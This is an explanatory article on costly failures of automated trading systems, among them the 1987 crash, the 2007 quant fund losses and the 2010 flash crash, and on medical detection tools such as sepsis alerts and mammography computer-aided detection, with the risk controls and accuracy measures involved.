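# Costly failures of early automated trading systems and medical detection tools

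## How automated trading and medical detection work, and how their failures are measured

Automated trading systems are computer programs that place orders in financial markets, following either rules written in advance or patterns learned from data. Medical detection tools are programs that search patients' records or images and flag people who probably have a disease. Both have been on sale for decades. Trading programs have lost firms and their clients hundreds of millions of dollars, sometimes in under an hour, and detection tools in ordinary hospital use have missed many or even most of the patients they were meant to find. Software in both fields turns data into orders or alerts far faster than people can review them, and the harm from a bad order or alert depends on the checks in place.

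### From a decision to a position

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy 500,000 shares of a company at about $20 each. Sending the whole order to the exchange at once would be a mistake, because few sellers have that many shares ready at any moment and anyone who saw the order would raise their price. The manager instead uses an execution algorithm, which is software that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market by set rules. Currency traders use these programs too. *FX execution algorithms contribute to market functioning but bring new challenges* (2020), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements, says they help the currency market function but bring new risks.

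The manager's order for 500,000 shares is the parent order, and the small orders that the software sends out to fill it are child orders. One common method spreads the child orders over the day in proportion to other traders' volume, so more go out in a busy half-hour than in a quiet one. The program might bid for 300 shares at $19.99, cancel after a few seconds because nobody sells, then bid $20.00 on a different exchange. When a seller appears, the exchange matches the two orders and reports a "fill" to the program. The fills add up to a position, which is the amount of a security that a firm holds (long) or owes (short) at a given moment. By the close of trading, the fund is long 500,000 shares.

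Beason and Wahal (2020), in *Trading Algorithms*, counted 300 million child orders from 2.3 million parent orders, or about 130 for each parent. They put the notional volume at $2.1 trillion and the volume that actually traded at $388 billion, so most of what the algorithms sent out never became a trade, which is normal. A person makes the first decision and everything after that runs unattended, so the checks have to be automatic too.

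The earliest of them is the pre-trade limit, an automatic check that blocks an order before it reaches the market if the order is too large or would take the firm past a set exposure. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes several. A maximum order size rejects any single order above a set quantity. A maximum intraday position rejects an order that could push the trader's holdings past a ceiling, counting orders still waiting in the market as already filled. A price tolerance rejects an order priced too far from the current market price. The trader, the broker and the exchange can each run a size check, and FIA adds that a system should refuse to trade any instrument that has no size limit.

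Different errors require different limits. If the manager types 5,000,000 instead of 500,000, a size check on the parent order will catch it. If the algorithm fails to keep track of its fills and keeps buying, each child order is still for 300 shares and passes every size check, so only a limit on the total position or on repetition will stop it. For this reason, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires firms to run a throttle that shuts the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

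In the United States the central requirement is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange unfiltered, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule covers orders entered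 by hand as well as those generated by computer. It does not cover futures contracts.

Staff monitor orders that are within the limits in real time, using screens and alarms that show what the algorithms are doing. The European Commission's regulation requires this monitoring from both the trader in charge and risk staff who do not report to that trader, and it allows up to five seconds between an event and the alert. At the rate in the SEC's example, an algorithm would send 5,000 orders worth a total of $30 million in those five seconds, and staff would then still need time to work out what the alert means.

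The final control is the kill switch, which stops a system from sending orders and cancels those outstanding. FIA regards it as a last resort, and possibly redundant where everyone has adequate pre-trade limits. It has no effect on orders that have already filled, so the firm still owns whatever the software bought and has to sell it for whatever price it can get.

A firm can have every control described above and still have gaps in its protection if people set the controls badly. The *Market Access Rule* from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists faults such as exempting whole types of order from the price checks and setting unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks.

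### What a trading failure costs

A headline figure for a trading failure can refer to different things, including notional value and the firm's own loss. Notional value is the full market value of the securities ordered or traded. Suppose faulty software at a brokerage buys a million unwanted shares at $20 each, for a notional value of $20 million. If the brokerage then sells them at an average of $19.40, its own loss is $600,000, or 3% of the notional value. The SEC's $720 million is also a notional value, and of orders rather than trades, so it gives very little indication of what anyone would have lost.

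If the shares had landed in a client's account and the brokerage had not reimbursed the client, the $600,000 would have been the client's loss. Clients can also lose money by trading at a price that another party's software has distorted. These losses tend to be the hardest to measure because they are spread across many accounts and may not appear in the firm's own books.

Temporary falls in market value produce the largest figures but are the least informative measure of a trading failure. If runaway selling pushes a company with 500 million shares from $20 down to $18 for ten minutes, its market value drops by $1 billion and then recovers. Nobody has paid out $1 billion, although the people who sold at $18 lost money and the people who bought from them gained roughly as much. US share prices fell in this way in May 2010, dropping by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovering.

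Regulators set fines according to the rules a firm broke, and a fine may be a small fraction of the trading loss. When Knight Capital's order router failed one morning in August 2012, the firm built up several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and the failure led to a trading loss of more than $460 million and a $12 million penalty, according to Courthouse News.

### From a patient's record to an alert

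Much of the evidence on medical detection concerns sepsis, which is organ failure that occurs when the body's disordered response to an infection injures its own tissues. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) set out the definition now in general use, and the 2024 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* repeats it. More than 10% of patients who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria die in hospital, as do more than 40% of those who go into septic shock, the most severe form. Prompt treatment may improve the odds of survival, so hospitals have reason to want a warning.

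When a seventy-year-old woman comes in with pneumonia, for example, nurses enter her temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure into the hospital's record system, and the laboratory adds her blood results. The software periodically computes a score from the latest values. If the score is at or above the alert threshold, a message appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. The clinician goes to see her, and then either orders blood cultures and antibiotics or decides that this is ordinary pneumonia and closes the alert. Tools that analyze images work in much the same way, but they use a mammogram or chest X-ray instead of the record and often mark the image instead of sending a message.

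Detection can fail at any step. A blood result may come back late, or the score may stay low because the patient is unlike those the developers used to build the model. The hospital may have set the alert threshold too high. Even when an alert is correct, a doctor who has already closed nine false ones that shift may close it too, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue.

When sepsis software fails to flag a patient, her doctor may already have recognised the condition and started antibiotics, so a missed alert does not always mean a missed diagnosis. An alert that fires after treatment has begun can also count as a success in the statistics even though it helps nobody. Delayed treatment can make death more likely, but some patients recover after late treatment and some die after prompt treatment. Showing that a tool caused or prevented deaths therefore requires comparing deaths among similar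 patients with and without it. Such evidence has been scarce. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a study of alert volumes around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, noted that nobody had yet shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three proportions describe how a tool performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct.

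In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and uses a detection tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The tool would correctly flag 16 patients with sepsis and wrongly flag 98 without it, so about 86% of its alerts would be false.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

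Of the 114 alerts, 16 are right, which makes a positive predictive value of 14%, or about six false alarms for every true one. The tool is not especially bad. It is just that a tenth of a very large group outnumbers four-fifths of a very small one. In general, writing *p* for the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

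On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same tool with unchanged software raises 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 67% of its alerts are correct.

Lowering the alert threshold catches more patients who have the condition but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. To compare tools without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (some papers write AUC), the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the tool scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC doesn't account for how rare the condition is, a company can truthfully advertise a high AUROC for a product whose alerts are mostly wrong. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis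 care, therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds clinicians would use in practice.

Real results can resemble the invented table. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for a widely available model, with 14.5% of its alerts correct. Those figures count each hospital stay once. When the researchers counted every score the software produced, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. Both counts are valid, but a reader who sees only the first will get a much more favorable impression of how the model performs on the ward.

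Calculating any of these figures also requires knowing which patients had sepsis, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that no gold-standard test exists. Researchers therefore need an outcome label, a rule for counting a patient as having had the condition. Changing the rule turns some hits into misses. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who had tested the sepsis model of Epic Systems, a hospital software company, objected that the label in Epic's own analysis relied on billing codes alone, though he did not call the analysis wrong.

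### In what sense these systems were AI

Many of the older systems ran on hand-written rules, and readers today would not recognise some of them as AI. An early sepsis alarm, for instance, might check for two or more of four signs: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a pulse above 90, fast breathing, and an abnormal white blood cell count. This rule takes only a few lines of code, but it is crude. Singer and colleagues point out that many hospital patients meet it without ever having an infection, while one in eight patients in Australian and New Zealand intensive care who did have an infection and new organ failure did not meet it.

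Other systems were simple statistical models. Logistic regression multiplies each input (age, pulse, a blood result) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. People choose the inputs, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best fit past patients' records. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* identifies Epic's first model as a logistic regression, "penalized" to keep the weights small so that chance patterns count for less. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts* calls the same model artificial intelligence, a term loose enough to include it.

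Learned systems, in the narrower sense, are mainly neural networks. They can take raw input such as the pixels of an X-ray, and training adjusts a very large number of weights that determine which features of the image matter and how much. These systems are closest to what most people now mean by AI.

Accounts of AI failure group all three together because the failures often have little to do with how sophisticated the software was. In those cases, people let a program act or advise at a scale where nobody could check each output, and the surrounding controls were missing or badly set. FIA likewise applies its recommended controls to any trading technology, including AI. A fair objection is that we learn nothing about neural networks from a botched software installation at a brokerage, and calling both "AI" wrongly implies that we do.

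The difference matters most when someone has to find a fault. With hand-written rules, an engineer can read the code, find the bad line or bad installation, and test the repair. A fitted model can fail even when every line of code is correct, because the new patients differ from the old ones or because the outcome label was poor. Detecting such failures requires external validation, a test on patients or sites that played no part in building the model. Neural networks need the same test and are harder to inspect, since their weights do not correspond to anything a doctor could name. A network may have learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, such as the style of lettering that one hospital prints on its X-rays. It will then score very well on that hospital's X-rays but worse when it is tested on X-rays from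 elsewhere.

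## Automated selling in falling markets, 1987 to 2010

Pre-trade limits don't stop orders that look reasonable individually but reach the market together, or that keep coming after the buyers have left. Such selling contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987, the losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007 and the "flash crash" of May 2010. The software mostly worked as its owners intended, but its designers had assumed that others would take the other side of its trades.

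### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule that pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. Despite the name, it involved no insurer. A computer model calculated how to split a portfolio between shares and cash at each level of the market, so the fund sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. Most funds did this with stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, because one futures trade is quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. If the index fell after a fund sold futures, its gain on them offset part of the loss on its shares.

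Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after the market fell 10%, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually known as the Brady Commission. A fund that started with $1 billion in shares would have $900 million in shares after the 10% fall and would have sold futures covering $200 million. If the market then fell another 10%, the shares would lose $90 million and the futures would gain $20 million, for a net loss of $70 million.

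This works well enough for one fund. Suppose six funds, each with $10 billion in shares, follow the same rule. Together they sell $1.2 billion of futures for every 1% the index falls. Suppose also that every $1 billion of sales lowers the index by 0.5% (an invented figure), and that bad news lowers the index by 5% one morning.

| Round | Fall that sets off the selling | Futures sold | Further fall |
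|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $6.0 billion | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | $3.6 billion | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.8% | $2.2 billion | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.1% | $1.3 billion | 0.6% |

The rounds keep shrinking, and the index ends up 12.5% lower after $15 billion of sales. If *d* is the first fall and *k* is the further fall that each 1% drop causes through the funds' selling, then:

total fall = *d* / (1 − *k*)

Here *k* is 0.6. If only one fund followed the rule, *k* would be 0.1 and the 5% fall would grow to about 5.6%. With ten funds, *k* would reach 1 and the selling would continue until outside buyers stepped in. Real markets have such buyers, and how much a sale moves the price varies from hour to hour, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

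By October 1987 the rule governed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, and that total had more than quadrupled within the year. A poor trade figure and a proposed tax on corporate takeovers started a fall of about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. To follow their models, the insurers (the firms running these programs) needed to make at least $12 billion of sales, but they had managed less than $4 billion by Friday's close. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70% of the client's remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see these sales coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

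On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of the day's futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of actual shares. The selling spread from futures to shares through index arbitrage, in which a trader buys whichever of the two is cheaper and sells the other. After about 2 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system was running so late that many arbitrageurs stopped making these trades. Futures then lost some of their last buyers and fell far below the price of the shares, and this gap frightened off people who might have bought shares. The S&P 500 futures finished the day down 29%.

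The Brady Commission concluded that bad news triggered the 1987 crash and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then drove prices down further. It blamed an "illusion of liquidity" in which each portfolio insurer assumed it could sell quickly, even though all the others would be selling too.

Economists still dispute how much of the fall this explains. The insurers' $6 billion was only about 15% of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded that day. Among the large institutions in the commission's sample, mutual funds sold more shares in New York than portfolio insurers did ($2.2 billion against $1.7 billion). Markets abroad fell too. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that share prices had dropped that month in all 23 countries he compared, most of which had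 little or no portfolio insurance. The commission argued that other markets would naturally follow New York down because it dominated world trading.

A committee of inquiry at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, also questioned the gap between futures and share prices. Its *Final Report* (1988) attributed part of the gap to trading delays and late price reports in New York. If a share has not traded since Friday, its official price is still Friday's, and futures will look cheap beside it. The commission accepted this explanation for Monday's first hour. The Chicago committee had an obvious interest in defending futures, but its point about stale prices is sound. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1988) complained that Wall Street disliked the commission's report too.

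Portfolio insurance cannot have started the fall, and the foreign losses suggest that shares would have dropped a long way without it. The case that it deepened the fall is much stronger, because the insurers sold huge amounts into a falling market, regardless of price. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the 508-point drop their sales caused.

### Funds that held the same shares, August 2007

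Twenty years later, a group of computer-driven hedge funds suffered some of the worst losses in their history during two days when the wider market barely moved. These funds used statistical models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds more to sell short (borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less). They were known as "market-neutral" because they kept the two sides roughly equal, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

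Several quantitative funds lost heavily in the week of 6 August 2007. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects the losses reported in the press. A leading fund at Renaissance Technologies was down 8.7% for the month so far, Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18%, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A move of that size is practically impossible if the statistical model behind the figure is right, so it is more likely that the model had left something out.

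Khandani and Lo argue that the strategy had not accounted for other funds. They suggest that one or more large market-neutral portfolios had to be turned into cash quickly, perhaps because the owner was losing money on mortgage-related investments elsewhere. Selling the shares the owner held pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Any fund with similar positions therefore lost money on both its holdings and its short sales.

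Borrowing made this far worse. Suppose a fund has $1 of its own capital behind $4 of shares it owns and $4 of shares it has sold short. If the first group falls by 3% and the second rises by 3%, the average share has not moved, but the fund has lost 24 cents of its dollar. Its risk rules require it to cut its positions, so it sells shares that other funds also own, and those funds lose money in turn. Khandani and Lo argue that these funds had been borrowing more over the years because growing competition had shrunk the profit on each trade.

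To test the idea without seeing any fund's accounts, they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy that bought the previous day's worst performers and sold short the best. They set the weight of each share by how far its return had differed from the average:

weight of share *i* = −(1/*N*) × (yesterday's return on *i* − yesterday's average return)

where *N* is the number of shares. This textbook strategy lost money on the same days as the real funds, which suggests that the trouble lay in what the funds had in common and not in a fault in anyone's code. Prices then rebounded sharply on Friday 10 August, as one would expect if forced sales had moved them and not bad news about the companies. Funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

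Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses tentative and warned that they might be "far off the mark", since no fund would show them its trades. Four years later, they returned to the question with records of individual market transactions (Khandani and Lo, 2011). Their simulations suggested a brief unwinding on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell appear to have withdrawn. This account fits the evidence well, but it is an inference from prices, and nobody has publicly identified the fund that sold first.

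### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about government debt in Europe. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the SEC later reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The report centers on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades electronically in Chicago.

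At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. The trader set no minimum price and no minimum time for the sales, which took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, using some manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time.

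Tying sales to volume normally makes sense, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next, and if volume rose to 40,000, it would sell 3,600. That afternoon, however, volume rose while buyers were disappearing. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The algorithm counted this trading as volume and sold faster.

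Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, told a conference of securities firms that orders to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts had been waiting in the market at the start of the day (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). By 2:40, orders for 15,000 remained, and a few minutes later, about 1,000. The best quoted prices stayed close together for most of this time, so a trader who watched only those prices would have had little warning.

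With almost nobody left to buy, prices dropped by about 5% in five minutes. Early figures from the SEC (2010) put the fall from the previous day's close as follows:

| Time (New York) | S&P 500 index | Dow Jones index | E-mini futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.78% | −1.51% | −1.78% |
| 2:40 p.m. | −4.35% | −3.91% | −4.43% |
| 2:45 to 2:47 p.m. | −8.58% | −9.16% | −9.18% |
| 3:00 p.m. | −4.90% | −5.00% | −5.12% |
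| 4:00 p.m. | −3.30% | −3.26% | −3.48% |

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard on the exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic pauses the market when the orders already waiting would move the price too far in one jump. The pause gave other firms time to enter new buy orders, and when trading resumed the price began to rise. The algorithm kept selling as the price recovered, until 2:51.

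Individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms that normally quoted prices had set their own systems to pause automatically when prices moved too fast or losses reached a set limit. Some staff suspected that their data feeds were broken. Once these firms had withdrawn, the only bids left for some shares were "stub quotes", placeholders of a penny or so that nobody had expected to trade. An order to sell "at the market" takes the best bid available, so some investors sold shares in large companies for a cent. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, fell to 23% below their earlier price and, a minute later, to 36% below. They rose by more than 25% over the next five minutes.

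That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices more than 60% away from the price at 2:40. Sales of Procter & Gamble at its lowest price were not cancelled, because it had fallen only 36%. About $57 billion of shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, but there is no good estimate of how much investors lost by selling in those minutes.

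### The dispute over what caused it

The regulators did not name the seller. CNNMoney (2010) noted that press reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quoted a company statement saying that its managers had wanted to reduce their exposure to shares "quickly". If so, the algorithm did roughly what they wanted, though they probably did not foresee the consequences.

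CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, rejected the idea that this order had brought the market down. It pointed out that the 75,000 futures contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of its contracts sold while the price was rising. CME Group also maintained that its markets had functioned properly all day. It had a commercial reason to think so, but nobody has seriously challenged the figures.

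Berman replied that the investigators had known since May that about half the order went through during the recovery. He said critics had missed their claim that the order changed how other traders behaved after a delay of several minutes. The hot-potato trading also makes CME Group's percentages less reassuring than they look. When computers pass the same contracts back and forth, total volume grows enormously, so a seller who wants to exit permanently can account for a small share of volume but a large share of what longer-term buyers have to absorb.

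Andrei Kirilenko, then the CFTC's chief economist, and several colleagues studied high-frequency traders using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders made almost a third of the day's trades but rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts at once, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The economists concluded that high-frequency traders did not set off the crash but made it worse by selling into a falling market. Berman reported similar behavior in shares, where 17 such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value traded. They became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, and their activity fell sharply afterwards. He also rejected the popular theory that they had caused the crash by flooding the exchanges with fake quotes.

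In April 2015, British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, at the request of US prosecutors. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. The prosecutors accused him of "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept several large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded but made it look as if heavy selling was coming. According to the prosecutors, he ran it for more than two hours on 6 May 2010, and his orders at times made up over a fifth of all visible offers to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention.

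The plea established that Sarao had deceived other traders, but not that he had caused the crash. His orders may have discouraged buyers when buyers were already scarce. But he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used the same methods on many other days without a crash. The mutual fund's order is more likely to have been the trigger, because the fund actually sold its contracts. Even so, the fall would probably have been smaller on a calmer day, or if the fund's trader had given the algorithm a minimum price.

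### Trading halts and price bands

The usual remedy for runaway selling is to pause trading. The Brady Commission recommended "circuit breakers", automatic halts that would apply to shares and futures together. It had some evidence from the day after the 1987 crash. At 12:15 p.m. on 20 October, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended its index futures, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points within half an hour. Companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares that day, so it is hard to say how much the halt achieved.

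Gould (1988) warned in testimony in June 1988 that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would be "self-defeating", since markets have to be able to reach new prices. The exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers that October and set wide limits. By 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading. In the flash crash, the Dow fell at most a little over 9%, at about 2:47 p.m., so the circuit breakers did not trigger.

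Within weeks of the crash, the SEC therefore approved a trial of trading pauses for individual shares. Exchanges paused any share in the S&P 500 that moved by 10% or more in five minutes. The SEC later extended the trial to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds. About a dozen shares hit the limit in the first few months. Berman thought the trial a success but expected something better to replace it, because a pause that follows a bad trade comes too late to prevent it. That November, the SEC also adopted the Market Access Rule, which would not have applied to the mutual fund's order because the order was for futures.

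The replacement, called limit up-limit down, began in 2013. It bars exchanges from executing trades outside a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during the main part of the day, so a share that has averaged $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The exchanges also reset the market-wide circuit breakers in 2013. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next morning.

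Share prices dropped steeply at the opening on 24 August 2015, and the new bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were halted, so they stopped quoting it, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Halting each security separately had recreated part of the problem that Berman described in 2010, when some firms were trading and others were not. The exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen.

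The market-wide breakers did better in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days that month, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and resumed without the penny trades of 2010. Prices kept falling despite the halts, and on 16 March the index closed down 12%. That is not necessarily a failure, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, which a halt cannot change. A halt can give buyers time to come back after a purely mechanical fall, as the five-second pause did in 2010.

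The bands also depend on software. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them led to trading halts in about 40 stocks. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, had been worth over $600,000 each but appeared to fall by more than 99%. A few traded at about $185 before the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading and cancelled the sales.

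## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2015

Between the stock market crashes of 1987 and 2010, US clinics adopted the first widely used medical detection software. It searched for breast cancer on mammograms, the breast X-rays doctors use to screen women without symptoms. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Two large studies of ordinary practice, from 2007 and 2015, found no clear sign that it helped radiologists catch more cancers, and the 2015 study raised the possibility that it made them miss some.

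### How the software worked and why clinics bought it

In routine screening, only about five women in a thousand have breast cancer, and a radiologist can overlook a tumor that is visible on the film. Two radiologists catch more small cancers than one, so many European programs have two people read every mammogram. Most American clinics use one reader, and computer-aided detection (CAD) offered them a second check without a second radiologist.

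ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology, was the first product to win approval. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) explains how it worked. A clinic digitized its films, and the radiologist read them as usual and formed a preliminary opinion. The software then put an arrow beside anything that looked like a mass or microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The radiologist looked again at those places and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The system cost $179,500.

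The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. According to the approval record, which the device database Beudamed reproduces, the system's marks appear only after the radiologist's initial reading. This order matters because a radiologist who sees the marks first may search the rest of the image less carefully.

R2 said its research suggested that radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker detected up to 85% of those. If both figures were right, the software would mark up to about 13 overlooked cancers for every 100 cancers present. But a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that the early studies in favor of CAD were laboratory tests of whether the software could mark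 cancers on selected mammograms. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, judged ImageChecker "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

Laboratory tests with radiologists also looked encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of which were cancers that earlier screening had not caught. The software raised the share of cancers they identified from 32% to 42%, but it also raised the share of healthy women they recalled from 17% to 24%. That seems a reasonable trade when a quarter of the cases are cancers. If the same changes carried over to 1,000 women in ordinary screening, five of whom had cancer, the software would lead to 70 more false recalls and, on average, half an additional cancer detected.

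Clinics were slow to buy computer-aided detection (CAD), and in 2001 radiologists used it on less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare to cover it, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. Use rose to 74% by 2008, although the first large study of CAD's effect in ordinary practice came out only in 2007. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 extra for each mammogram with CAD, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year.

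### The Fenton study, 2007

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues conducted the first large study of community clinics. They collected 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during that period, so the researchers could compare each one's results before and after, as well as facilities with and without the software. They counted a cancer as missed if the radiologist read the mammogram as normal and the woman was diagnosed within a year.

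After the seven facilities installed the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Out of every 1,000 women without cancer, about 128 were recalled for more tests, up from 98. Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Biopsies rose by about 20%.

Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the seven facilities had seen too few cancers to rule out chance. The number of cancers found hardly changed. The researchers estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies, according to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from NIH, the US agency that helped fund the study. The laboratory figures above imply a similar ratio, about 140 false recalls for each extra cancer, so the clinics'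 results were partly foreseeable.

### The Lehman study, 2015

Constance Lehman, a radiologist then at the University of Washington, and her colleagues used a much larger set of records, covering 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists in the study read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Cancer registries showed that 3,159 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

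| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies | – | up 19.7% | not reported | not reported |

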